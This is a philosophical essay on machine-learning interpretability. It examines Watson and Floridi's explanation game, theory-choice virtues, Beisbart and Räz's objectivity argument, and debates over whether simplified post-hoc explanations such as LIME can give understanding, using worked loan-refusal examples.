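Räz found no fixed way to weigh the factors that make simple models easier to grasp. Philosophers of science have found the same difficulty in choosing between scientific theories. They use the term "explanatory virtue" for a property that makes one explanation better than another, and two rival explanations may each have virtues that the other lacks.

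### Shared standards and different choices

Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five standards that scientists share. A good theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning it leads to new findings. He argued that scientists can accept all five and still reasonably choose different theories.

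One reason is that the standards are imprecise. For example, whether Copernicus's sun-centred system was simpler than Ptolemy's earth-centred one depends on what "simpler" means. To explain the general pattern of the planets' motion, such as why they sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in either system.

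The standards also conflict. Copernicus's moving earth contradicted the accepted physics of the time, which explained why stones fall and how water pumps work, so consistency favoured Ptolemy. Even when accuracy is the only standard, each of two rival theories can be more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory barely addressed those weights but could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

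Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, suggests that the problem of imprecision is really one of weighting. A scientist can split simplicity into two precise standards, fewer circles and less calculation, and then decide how much each should count. Okasha adds that Kuhn's view still rules out some choices, since no rational scientist could prefer a theory that does worse than its rival on every standard. Kuhn protested when critics said he had reduced science to "mob psychology".

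### Alice, Bob and the model

Watson and Floridi (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, brought this problem to machine learning and tried to make it precise. They imagine a game with two players, Alice and Bob. A model $f$ has made a prediction from a record $x$, and Alice wants to know why. Bob can run the model on any input, and he tries to help Alice learn to predict correctly what it would do with other, similar records.

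Bob has an easier job than most scientists. A trained model's output depends only on its inputs, the same input always gives the same output, and running the model takes almost no time or resources. He loses these advantages if Alice asks about something outside the inputs, such as whether postcode is a proxy for race. He then has to study how race and postcode are related, using whatever data he can find.

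Before they start, Alice has to specify the outcome she expected or wanted instead. If a model reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, the absence of closed loops explains why it did not answer 8, but she wants to know why it did not answer 1. She also has to choose a *level of abstraction*, the set of variables that the explanation should use. She would probably rather hear about curves and edges than about 784 separate pixels, and a biologist may prefer groups of genes that work together to single genes. Finally, she has to say which actions she is considering, which causes of the prediction she thinks possible, how probable each cause is, and how good or bad each action would be for her under each cause.

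Bob translates the data into Alice's variables and fits a simpler model $g$, such as LIME's linear surrogate, to the outputs of $f$. Alice then asks Bob what $g$ predicts for various inputs until she has formed her own model $h$ of $g$. The game has three scores.

- *Accuracy* depends on how often, or how badly, $g$ differs from $f$. This is faithfulness to the model, and has nothing to do with whether $f$ is right about the world. If $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, the error over $n$ cases is

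$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g(x_i), f(x_i)\big)$$

- *Simplicity* depends on how often or how badly $h$ differs from $g$. The formula is the same, with $h$ in place of $g$ and $g$ in place of $f$.
- *Relevance* is the expected utility of the best action open to Alice once she has heard the explanation $E$. For each action $a$, she multiplies its value under each possible cause $c_j$ by the probability of that cause, and adds up the results. Relevance is the largest total:

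$$\max_a \sum_j P(c_j \mid E)\, u(a, c_j)$$

Watson and Floridi's definition of simplicity is unusual because it doesn't mention an explanation's length. They doubt that anything is simple in itself, and they think it would be pointless to insist that one explanation is simpler than another if Alice understands the other better. Accuracy alone wouldn't help her either, since even a network's complete formula would count as perfectly accurate.

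### When the players find the best explanations

One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. The explanations that no other dominates make up the *Pareto frontier*. Alice cannot improve on any of these on one score without doing worse on another, so she has to choose among them according to what she cares about.

Watson and Floridi name three conditions under which the players are almost certain to reach the frontier, given enough data.

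- The kinds of model that Bob and Alice use for $g$ and $h$ must have limited flexibility, or, in technical terms, a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that models of that kind can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a chart it is three, because a line can separate any one of three corners of a triangle from the other two, but no four points allow every division. Without such a limit, a good score on the sampled cases might not carry over to new ones.
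- There must be a single correct answer to each of Alice's questions about what would happen if an input changed, and the data must be enough to find it.
- Alice must be rational, which here means that she revises her probabilities by Bayes's theorem and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The game is fast if every step is fast. The hard step is choosing the variables. With 20 features, Bob could use any of over a million subsets, and narrowing them down requires some knowledge of what interests Alice.

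This guarantee covers only the kinds of model that Bob tries and the variables that Alice asked for. Alice can set limits on how much inaccuracy, complexity and irrelevance she will accept, and every explanation on the frontier may exceed them. If so, she must lower her standards or start another round with different inputs.

### Does expected utility measure relevance?

Watson and Floridi argue for the third score with the example of a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, in a country where the law forbids discrimination by race but not by wealth. The bank refuses Alice, who is poor and black. Bob could explain the refusal by her poverty or by her race. If the four combinations of race and wealth are equally common, each explanation is wrong about a quarter of applicants, since the bank lends to poor white people and to wealthy black people. The two explanations are also equally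 easy to understand.

But Alice is wondering whether to sue. Suing is worth 5 to her if the reason was race and −1 if it was wealth, and doing nothing is worth 0. Watson and Floridi assume that either explanation would make her 90% sure of the reason it gives. After the poverty explanation, suing has an expected utility of

$$0.9(-1) + 0.1(5) = -0.4$$

so she does nothing and gets 0. After the race explanation, suing is worth

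$$0.1(-1) + 0.9(5) = 4.4$$

The race explanation is therefore more relevant, and it dominates because the other scores are equal. If people judged explanations only by accuracy and simplicity, the bank could always get away with citing her poverty.

The conclusion seems right, but the formula gives explanations higher scores for bringing good news. Before Alice hears an explanation, she thinks the two reasons equally likely, so she expects suing to be worth 0.5(−1) + 0.5(5) = 2 and would sue. The race explanation doesn't change her decision, and it scores highly because it makes her more hopeful. An equally accurate explanation that wrongly encouraged her to sue would get the same score. A better measure might take the true reason as given and compare the results of her decision with and without the explanation. The race explanation would then have no benefit, since she would have sued anyway,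 and the poverty explanation would be harmful because it would lead her to give up a case she could have won.

Bob could also have told her that the bank refused her because she was neither white nor wealthy. That explanation has two conditions and no errors. The example is therefore persuasive partly because it considers so few explanations, but the general point still holds, because a bank with something to hide would choose from a similarly short list.

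Existing methods ignored relevance in this sense. LIME and Shapley values did not even let users specify which alternative outcome they had in mind. Both explain how a prediction differs from the average one, so a person with an average credit score could not ask why their score was not higher. Watson later adapted Shapley values to people's preferences in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021). In his example, two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical records and want to reduce their risk of diabetes, but Bert will not eat less carbohydrate and Ernie will not eat less fat, so they get different explanations of the same prediction.

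### Audit, validation and discovery

What Alice stands to gain depends on why she is asking, and Watson and Floridi distinguish three purposes. One is an *audit*, in which people check whether a model treats anyone unjustly. Researchers had found, for instance, that online advertising systems showed ads for better-paid jobs to men more often than to women.

In *validation*, people check whether a model works for good reasons. One image classifier labelled every training picture of farm animals correctly, but mislabelled all the horses in a later test. Every training picture of a horse, and no other picture, had a small watermark, and the classifier had learned to identify horses by it. Watson and Floridi compare its earlier successes to reading the right time from a clock that stopped exactly a day ago.

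In *discovery*, people hope to learn about the world from what a model has learned. In the early 2000s, statistical studies of gene activity in breast cancer found that BRCA1 mutations often occurred with an especially aggressive form of the disease. If a model predicted the course of a poorly understood illness equally well, its explanations could suggest what to investigate next.

An explanation can be relevant for one of these purposes and useless for another. Learning that a classifier relies on watermarks doesn't help a biologist, but an engineer needs to know this before deciding whether to release the classifier.

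### Four explanations of one refusal

A constructed example shows what the frontier can and can't settle. A model has refused an applicant a loan, and Bob has found four explanations. Faithfulness is the share of similar cases in which an explanation correctly predicts the model's decision. Counting an explanation's conditions gives a crude measure of its simplicity. The applicant, who wants to know what to change before she applies again, rates each explanation's relevance from 0 to 1.

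| Explanation | Faithfulness | Conditions | Relevance to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low income | 0.70 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B: low income, a late payment and a new job | 0.85 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C: a list of twelve conditions | 0.97 | 12 | 0.2 |
| D: low income, a new address and foreign birth | 0.68 | 3 | 0.5 |

D is less faithful than A, has more conditions and is less relevant. A is therefore better however the applicant weighs the three measures, and choosing it over D involves no trade-off.

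A, B and C are on the frontier, and each is best under some weighting. Suppose the overall score is faithfulness, plus relevance times a weight $r$, minus a penalty $s$ for each condition.

| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1$, $s = 0.02$ | **1.58** | 1.39 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| $r = 0.2$, $s = 0.02$ | 0.86 | **0.91** | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| $r = 0$, $s = 0.01$ | 0.69 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.65 |

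(Being on the frontier does not guarantee this. If B's faithfulness were only 0.72, it would still be more faithful than A and have fewer conditions than C, but no weighted sum of this kind would put it first.)

Now an auditor uses the same four explanations to find out whether the model discriminates by origin. She rates their relevance as 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, with D highest because only D mentions place of birth. D therefore joins the frontier. With the weights in the first row of the table, D also scores highest overall, as the scores become 0.78, 1.09, 1.13 and 1.52.

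The auditor asks a different question from the applicant, so a different thing is relevant, even though she gives relevance no more weight than the applicant did. Two applicants who disagree about A and C may only be weighing the same facts differently, and each could accept the other's choice as reasonable. The applicant and the auditor don't disagree about anything, but neither could reach the other's answer by adjusting the weights, because no weighting of the applicant's ratings would put D first. Zednik's roles capture this difference, which weights alone cannot represent.

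In practice, a bank that kept only the explanations on the frontier for applicants would discard D before any auditor saw it.

But a high relevance rating doesn't make D true. D is the least faithful of the four, and C predicts 97% of the decisions without mentioning place of birth. Perhaps place of birth makes little difference to the model, or perhaps some of C's twelve conditions act as proxies for it. The auditor should treat D as a suspicion and test it by changing the place of birth in the records.

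### Three criteria from Murdoch and colleagues

A year earlier, Murdoch and colleagues had proposed three criteria that look similar. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation has *relevancy* if it gives a particular audience insight, which their definition of interpretability already required.

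| What someone might measure | Watson and Floridi | Murdoch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is right about the world | Not scored | Predictive accuracy |
| Whether the explanation is right about the model | Accuracy | Descriptive accuracy |
| Whether the person can follow the explanation | Simplicity | No separate criterion |
| Whether it is any use to that person | Relevance, as expected utility | Relevancy, as insight |

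Watson and Floridi differ from Murdoch and colleagues mainly in that they take the model as given and compare explanations of it. Murdoch and colleagues also consider which model to build, and they describe a conflict between predictive and descriptive accuracy. A complicated model may predict better than a simple one but be harder to describe correctly. Murdoch and colleagues think descriptive accuracy can matter more in a fairness audit. The two kinds of accuracy do not always conflict, since a model with few parameters can do well on all three criteria when only a few factors matter.

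Leaving out predictive accuracy is a serious gap when the goal is discovery. Biologists learn nothing about a disease from a perfectly faithful explanation of a model that is wrong about it. Watson and Floridi do say that discovery depends on the model performing well, but none of their scores measures how well it performs. The gap hardly matters for an audit, because a bank's model can discriminate whether or not its predictions are right.

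Relevancy is also a looser notion than expected utility. Murdoch and colleagues say that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different interpretations of the same genetic model, but that these should be consistent with one another. This requirement seems a useful safeguard. The explanation game has no equivalent, so Bob could satisfy four people in Alice's role with inconsistent explanations, provided each was accurate enough.

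### Signs of truth and aids to use

Some virtues indicate that an explanation is true, while others make it more usable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, reserve "explanatory virtues" for properties that reliably indicate truth, and call the properties that scientists prefer in practice "explanatory values". *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling standards of theory choice either "virtues" or "values", because both words suggest that people choose the standards freely. Two people can legitimately hold opposite values, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong.

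Accuracy is the only one of Watson and Floridi's scores that concerns truth, and Bob measures it by running the model and counting $g$'s mistakes. They define simplicity by what Alice can follow. Relevance depends on what she can use, and the value of a lawsuit has no bearing on whether the model used her race. The trade-off therefore differs from Kuhn's, where Kepler and Galileo could take the simplicity of Copernicus's system as a reason to believe it. The relevance of an explanation gives Alice no reason to believe it, though she may reasonably accept a few errors in return for something she can use.

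Simplicity can be a virtue of either kind, depending on how one measures it. A rule with twelve conditions can fit accidents of Bob's sample more easily than a rule with one. If both fitted the sample equally well, the shorter rule would usually be more likely to hold for new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. They warn that different measures may rank the same explanations differently. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024), which applies lists of virtues to machine learning, counts explanations with fewer requirements as simpler, but classes this simplicity as an aesthetic virtue.

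Usefulness can also be evidence of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat success on a practical task as a form of fruitfulness. For example, researchers have tested features they found in networks by using them to make a model unlearn something, which would probably fail if the features weren't real. Such indirect evidence matters most when comparing accounts of a network's internals, because conflicting accounts may predict the same outputs. Bob needs it less, because he can check his explanation on as many new inputs as he likes.

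### Objections to the game

An obvious objection is that few refused applicants could state the probabilities and utilities that the game requires from Alice. Watson and Floridi answer that idealisation is normal in science, as with frictionless planes in physics, and that Alice can start with vague inputs and refine them each round. They add that "Alice" may be a group of people working with software. This last answer creates a problem for their definition of simplicity, because a computer can copy almost any $g$ without error. If Alice includes a computer, nearly every explanation counts as simple. The score is meaningful only if $h$ is the model in a person's head.

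A second worry is that if simplicity and relevance depend on Alice, any explanation could count as good. Watson and Floridi reply that once she has fixed her inputs, no further choice affects the scores. This is a fair answer for each score separately, but it leaves open how to choose between explanations on the frontier and how to compare explanations at different levels of abstraction, which they say may be impossible to rank against each other.

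Rudin denies that people have to give up accuracy for interpretability. Many different models often predict about equally well, and she expects some of them to be interpretable, so people could use one of those for important decisions instead of explaining an opaque one. Watson and Floridi reply that nothing guarantees this, since no kind of model is best at every problem, and that companies would keep even a simple model secret. The first reply is weak, because Rudin needs interpretable models to do well only on the problems people actually have. The second identifies a real obstacle, but it is a legal one. Even if Rudin is right, her objection is about which model to use, and if a bank insists on an opaque one, its customers still face the trade-off between explanations.

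Others, including Zerilli and colleagues in 2018, complain of a double standard because people are not transparent either, as Lipton also pointed out. Watson and Floridi accept this but argue that we can ask more of models because we can get more from them. It is very hard to prove that a loan officer discriminated if the officer denies it, whereas anyone with access to a model can run it again with a different applicant.

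Watson's thesis adds the objection that explanations never end. Alice and Bob together turn inputs into predictions, so a second Alice could ask for an explanation of how they do it. He replies that each game ends when it has met its own Alice's needs, and that a long chain of games would lose information along the way.

The game also assumes that Bob is on Alice's side. This may be its least realistic assumption, and none of these objections addresses it. In the dispute over the Austrian phone contract, the firm that had to explain the credit score had also produced it. Watson suggests that later versions of the game could give Bob his own interests, or have him compete with a rival, Carol, while Alice chooses between their explanations.

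### Can three numbers capture the virtues?

The three scores are on different scales, and Okasha explains why it is risky to get around this by using only the order in which each score ranks the explanations. He treats each standard as a voter and applies a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions: it works for every possible set of rankings, it follows the voters when they all agree, its order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, and no single voter always gets their way.

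The loan example shows how pairwise comparisons can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose the auditor prefers whichever of two explanations does better on two of the three measures. She will prefer B to A and C to B because each is more faithful and more relevant than the one before, D to C because it is shorter and more relevant, and A to D because it is shorter and more faithful.

A weighted sum avoids the circle because it always produces an order, but its numbers have to mean something. In the second row of weights above, B beats A when each condition lowers the score by 0.02, but A wins by 0.83 to 0.82 when each condition lowers it by 0.05. Nobody could find the right deduction by studying the model. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, makes the same complaint about adding up points for theories, and proposes grades in words, such as "good" or "fair".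 His rule compares the middle grades first. If an astronomer of around 1600 gave Ptolemy "good", "good" and "fair", and Copernicus "very good", "good" and "bad", the middle grades would be equal and Ptolemy would win because his grades are closer together. If the astronomer counted simplicity twice, Copernicus would win. The rule therefore needs only rougher judgements, but the astronomer still has to choose the weights.

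*Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* is more pessimistic, and argues that escaping Arrow's result would require implausibly fine distinctions between the virtues of theories. For explanations of models, this is a bigger problem for some scores than for others. Bob can measure faithfulness to two decimal places by running enough cases, although an average may hide errors about the people an auditor is worried about. He can also measure how well Alice predicts $g$. But an applicant probably couldn't reliably tell a relevance of 0.6 from one of 0.5.

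Watson and Floridi mostly avoid the problem by letting Alice choose an explanation from the frontier. This works for one person with a patient helper. But a bank that sends an automatic letter to every refused applicant has to choose one explanation for each, so somebody at the bank must decide in advance how to weight the virtues and whose question the letter should answer.

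## Beisbart and Räz's argument of 2022 that plural standards can be objective

Beisbart and Räz try to show that interpretability can depend on the audience without being a matter of taste. If someone at the bank has to decide which virtues matter in a refusal letter, a good explanation may seem to be whatever the bank or the customer prefers. Beisbart and Räz say that interpretability would hold little interest if it never gave anyone insight, but that computer scientists would have little reason to study it if it depended mainly on people's feelings.

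### The argument in steps

Their argument takes up only a few sentences, so it helps to separate the steps.

1. People who deal with a model ask different questions about it, as Zednik argued.
2. They also give different weight to virtues such as accuracy and simplicity, as Watson and Floridi argued.
3. These differences settle which aspects of interpretability matter to a given person.
4. They do not settle whether an explanation has dealt with a given aspect. That is a matter of fact.

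Two people can therefore judge the same model's interpretability differently and both be right, but either could still be wrong about whether an explanation gives them what they need.

Beisbart and Räz state the fourth step without defending it. The best defence is probably that a standard can depend on facts about a person without depending on that person's opinion. Whether a shoe fits depends on whose foot it is, but the wearer can't make it fit by deciding that it does. Likewise, whether a teller can follow a decision tree depends on her memory and training, which are facts about her.

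### A claim with four blanks

The claim can be written as a schema. This is a reconstruction, since Beisbart and Räz do not put it this way:

> Model M is interpretable to person S, for question Q, to standard V.

"This model is interpretable" fills in only the first blank, the model. The standard V should specify how much time and help the person gets. Otherwise nearly every model would qualify, because a patient expert with good software can learn something about any of them.

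Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant. The bank gives her and an auditor the same LIME list, which shows that low income counted most against her and a late payment came second.

| | Applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which changes to my income or payments would get me the loan? | Does birthplace affect the model's decisions? |
| Standard | After ten minutes with the list, she correctly predicts the decision for at least 16 of 20 altered versions of her application | She can detect any effect of birthplace that changes more than 1% of decisions |
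| Result | She gets 17 right | She cannot tell, because the list covers only one case |

The model is interpretable to the applicant in the sense she cares about, but not to the auditor in hers. Each can accept both results. If one calls the model interpretable and the other denies it, they contradict each other only if they filled in the blanks the same way. Neither can alter her result by changing her mind. If the applicant had felt sure she understood the model but got only nine answers right, she would have been wrong.

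*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar position from statistics. It defines an interpretability task by the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. Once researchers have fixed these, they can measure how well an explanation does. But the paper also warns that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. All of them would then meet the standard as a matter of fact, though at least one would be wrong about the network. The fourth step still holds, but it establishes less than it might seem to.

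### Who chooses the standard?

In the fourth step, Beisbart and Räz say it is a fact whether an aspect has been "appropriately addressed", but the word "appropriately" presupposes a standard. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a comparison of explanation methods in which the best one agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Researchers can measure this agreement, but they can't learn from studying the model whether 85% is enough.

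An explanation is always relevant *to* somebody, but once that person's goal is fixed, its relevance to the goal is a matter of fact. Suppose the applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again, and the bank tells her about her income. If no raise she could realistically get would change the decision, the explanation doesn't help her, and she is wrong if she considers it relevant. If "relevant" only means that she finds the explanation interesting, her opinion does settle the matter, and the fourth step fails for that aspect. It would be better to leave this kind of relevance out of interpretability.

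A harder case is a firm that picks whichever standard its product already meets. Suppose a bank's model approves 85% of applicants. The explanation "the model approves everyone" then matches the model's decision for 85% of them. The bank could adopt 85% agreement as its standard and truthfully report meeting it, even though the explanation would be useless to every applicant the model refused.

The bank's choice is mistaken not only because customers would dislike it, but also because overall agreement with the model does not measure whether refused customers can learn why it refused them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a real example of this kind of error. Researchers took BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a simple classifier, with some success, to tell from the network's internal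 activity whether a review was positive. Such success therefore does not prove that a network has learned to recognise opinions, because this network had learned nothing. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) A sensible precaution is to run the same method on a random network and see how much better the trained one does.

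A standard can also be wrong for its purpose. Sullivan describes a model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021 to measure nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This made farms look more responsible for the pollution than they were, and the institute later removed the simplification. The same simplification might have been harmless in a model with another purpose.

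When the purpose is to find out how a network works, some weightings are also worse than others because they make a researcher more likely to accept a false explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard certain virtues as signs of truth, so ignoring them raises that risk whatever the researcher prefers. By contrast, an applicant who prefers a short letter to a complete one is not making a mistake.

People's purposes can still conflict. The bank may want an explanation that reduces complaints, while the customer wants one that helps her complain. Facts about the model can't settle whose purpose should count, and Beisbart and Räz set moral questions aside. Sullivan wants researchers to ask which purpose an explanation should serve, as well as which one it does serve. She warns of "explanation hacking", in which people exploit the flexibility of these methods to show users only explanations they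 will find agreeable. The schema can't prevent such hacking, but it makes it easier to notice, because the bank has to say whose question it has answered and how well.

### Is understanding the single core?

Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability is about objectual understanding. They like this idea because understanding a whole subject includes answers to several types of question, not only why-questions. Oh and Jin (2026) write in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that objectual understanding typically requires knowing about a subject and grasping how the things in it are connected. The connections may be merely logical or statistical, and a person can have some objectual understanding without an explanation.

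This seems to restore a single concept of interpretability without restoring a single ranking. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, uses the New York subway as an example of something complex that people want to understand. A commuter may know how to get home when a line closes, while a signalling engineer knows why closing that line delays another. Each understands the subway better than the other in some respect, and the idea of understanding a subway doesn't determine which respect matters more. If interpretability is like this, it has several aspects, but "interpretable" need not have several senses. Beisbart and Räz seem comfortable with this, since they say the idea may be worth pursuing even if no unified picture results.

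Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, is more hopeful about a unified concept. He calls a model interpretable for a stakeholder if that stakeholder can understand it well enough, and he thinks this definition removes the conceptual confusion Krishnan complained about. However, he mainly has in mind understanding why a model made a decision, rather than objectual understanding. His definition provides a common vocabulary, but it has to leave open who the stakeholder is and how much understanding is enough, so most of the schema's blanks still need to be filled in.

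### Feeling that one understands

If interpretability is a kind of understanding, asking people whether they understand may be a poor way to test it. Beisbart and Räz cite the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor sign of a good explanation because hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence it. Explanations of models seem especially open to hindsight. For example, a refused applicant hears the explanation after she knows the decision, and almost any list of weaknesses in her application will seem to explain it.

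Several philosophers would instead test what people can do. Páez adopts the view of Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski that understanding something means being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it. A made-up rule in Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* shows how such a test could work. A parole system classes a prisoner as high-risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21, and as low-risk otherwise. It classes an 18-year-old with an offence of 7 as low-risk. The test could ask how the system would class the prisoner if only the age changed, to 30, or if only the offence score changed, to 9. The answer to both questions is low-risk, because each change meets only one of the rule's two conditions. Making both changes produces high-risk. Somebody who remembers only that age and seriousness raise the risk would probably get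 both questions wrong, perhaps without feeling any less confident.

Páez cites a 2020 study that tested people in this way and found that saliency maps helped them very little in predicting a network's output for new images.

Prediction is not quite enough, though, because someone could simulate an agent and predict its behaviour with high confidence, yet be no closer to knowing why it behaves that way, as Zerilli points out. The test, like Watson and Floridi's simplicity score, is therefore meaningful only if people have to answer without a computer.

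The philosopher Henk de Regt similarly holds that, to understand a phenomenon, scientists need not only knowledge but also skills, such as being able to anticipate what a theory implies without going through the whole derivation. But he thinks the criteria for understanding change with the historical and scientific context. In the seventeenth century, people generally found a theory of mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on one another by contact. In the eighteenth, after the success of Newton's theory of gravitation, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. De Regt thinks it would be unfair to the history of science to call only one of these positions correct.

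De Regt goes further than Beisbart and Räz, who argue that the audience determines which aspects matter. He holds that the context also helps determine what counts as understanding at all. His view probably doesn't support the bank's convenient standard, because the theory, as Páez describes it, still requires people's inferences to fit the evidence and to be consistent with one another. De Regt's examples are also of whole sciences whose standards changed because a theory succeeded, which is very different from one firm lowering the standard for its own product.

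### Must an explanation be true?

Beisbart and Räz also discuss whether explanations of models have to be factive, that is, true. A full account of a large network is too complicated for anyone to use, so a usable one has to be simplified, which seems to make it false. It is puzzling how a false explanation could help anyone.

Rudin states the second half of this dilemma more strongly in a 2019 passage that Páez quotes: "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it, and nobody would need the original.

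This argument proves less than it is meant to. The formula $|x|$ is a short and exact explanation of the two-unit network that computes absolute values. Rudin could answer that people should then throw away the network and use $|x|$, which is the kind of advice she gives anyway. But that answer works only for explanations of a whole model. An explanation of a single decision can be incomplete and still entirely true. "With $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan" is either true or false, and the bank can check by running the model. Sullivan objects that such statements also involve a kind of simplification, since a method has to select one among many, and different ones may conflict. A selective statement can mislead people without being false, so the dilemma leaves out explanations that are true but incomplete.

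Methods such as LIME do give false descriptions, however, because they represent a non-linear model as if it were linear. For such cases, Beisbart and Räz propose requiring truth for explanation but not for understanding. Many philosophical accounts of explanation already require truth, while some philosophers, such as Catherine Elgin, argue that simplified models can provide understanding. On this proposal, nobody can yet explain how large networks work, but people can gain a moderate understanding of them from partly false models. They need not believe the false parts, since researchers can use a model while staying aware of where it is wrong, a point Beisbart and Räz take from Jonathan Kvanvig.

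Factivists, who hold that understanding also requires truth, have two replies. Insa Lawler argues that falsehoods can help people reach understanding but are not part of what they understand. This view allows the use of simplified models, and an applicant with a LIME list would probably act the same whether Lawler or Elgin is right. Kareem Khalifa poses a more serious threat by arguing that to understand something is basically to know an explanation of it, or to come close to that. If so, explanation can't require truth unless understanding does too. Beisbart and Räz admit this and leave the general dispute open.

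Páez, who had already proposed understanding as the field's aim, also argues that the field should change its label from "explainable" AI to one such as "understandable" AI. One of his reasons is weak. He says nobody can verify a network's hidden weights, because many different weights would have produced an equally accurate model. Training could indeed have found other weights, but anyone who has the network's file can look up the ones it did find.

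### Fleisher's comparison with the gas laws

Critics of post-hoc methods often say that these methods produce rationalisations rather than explanations. Fleisher reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises: the explaining model computes a different function from the original, it does not match the original perfectly, and a model with both faults probably does not provide much understanding. He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because many scientific models have both faults.

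His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is true of no real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for both:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $a$ allows for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for their size. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0°C in a 22.4-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by about half a percent. In a one-litre container, the simple law gives 22.4 atmospheres and the corrected one 19.8, so the simple law's figure is about 13% too high. Students still learn something real about gases from the simple law, and chemists know when to stop relying on it.

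Fleisher thinks that LIME's falsehoods have the same benefits as those in scientific models. They make the model simple enough to understand. They also show what doesn't matter, as when the ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero or LIME greys out parts of a picture. Finally, they direct attention to one pattern among many. For example, biologists who want to know why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours use a model with an infinite population and asexual reproduction. They know that finite numbers and sex affect evolution, but leaving them out makes it easier to see how sharing is beneficial in the long run. Similarly, LIME ignores large changes to an application because an applicant is more likely to be able to make small ones.

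The comparison with the gas law answers the claim that a false model can't provide understanding, but it is a weaker defence of LIME. Sullivan notes that the gas law works partly because its intended users know enough physics to recognise the simplification. Many people who receive explanations of models know little about machine learning, so they can't discount the false parts as Kvanvig recommends. For example, a customer told that her postcode had zero influence may believe it.

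Sullivan also asks how one could tell a successful simplification from a deceptive one. Her first test is whether the simple model $e$ gives the same answer as the original model $b$ for every input. Her second is whether the features that $e$ treats as irrelevant really are irrelevant. If $X$ is the full set of features, then removing any set $Y$ of the supposedly irrelevant ones should leave the decision unchanged:

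$$b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

The tests can give different results. Suppose a model refuses everyone from one postcode, and everyone there, but no other applicant, has a low income. The explanation "it refuses people with low incomes" matches every decision the bank has made, but deleting an applicant's postcode may change the decision. Sullivan reports that researchers have hidden the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, which suggests that these methods do not reliably pass the second test. She knew of no experiment that had tested it directly.

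Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which feature mattered most, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He claims only that there is no reason in principle why such methods must fail, and he seems to be right about that.

Whether a falsehood does harm also depends on the question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers want explanations to describe approximately the same algorithm that the network uses, rather than to be just-so stories that give an illusion of understanding. LIME's formula works in a completely different way from the network, which is a decisive fault for these researchers but need not matter to an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help. Even she needs some things to be true, and Fleisher himself says that if a bank cites low income to justify a refusal,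 the low income must really have driven the decision.

### Zerilli's comparison with human reasons

Zerilli defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the ones people give for their own decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as a belief that the ban would protect parks and a wish to protect them. They don't ask for scans of the members' brains. He argues that the same sort of explanation should normally be enough when a machine takes over a human decision-maker's job.

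Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its code, but that it is far easier to treat the computer as a player who wants to win. They can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect one of the top few. Zerilli thinks an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided it lets people predict the system's behaviour significantly better than chance. If a parole tool associated Hispanic heritage with crime, for example, a prisoner who knew this could challenge the tool's score without knowing anything else about how it worked. Zerilli does not claim that machines literally have beliefs and desires.

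"Better than chance" is a low standard when somebody's freedom is at stake. Zerilli sets a higher one by requiring explanations of machines to predict at least as well as human decision-makers' explanations of themselves. But he admits that it may be impossible to measure how well the human explanations predict, which would make it hard to tell whether an explanation of a machine meets his standard.

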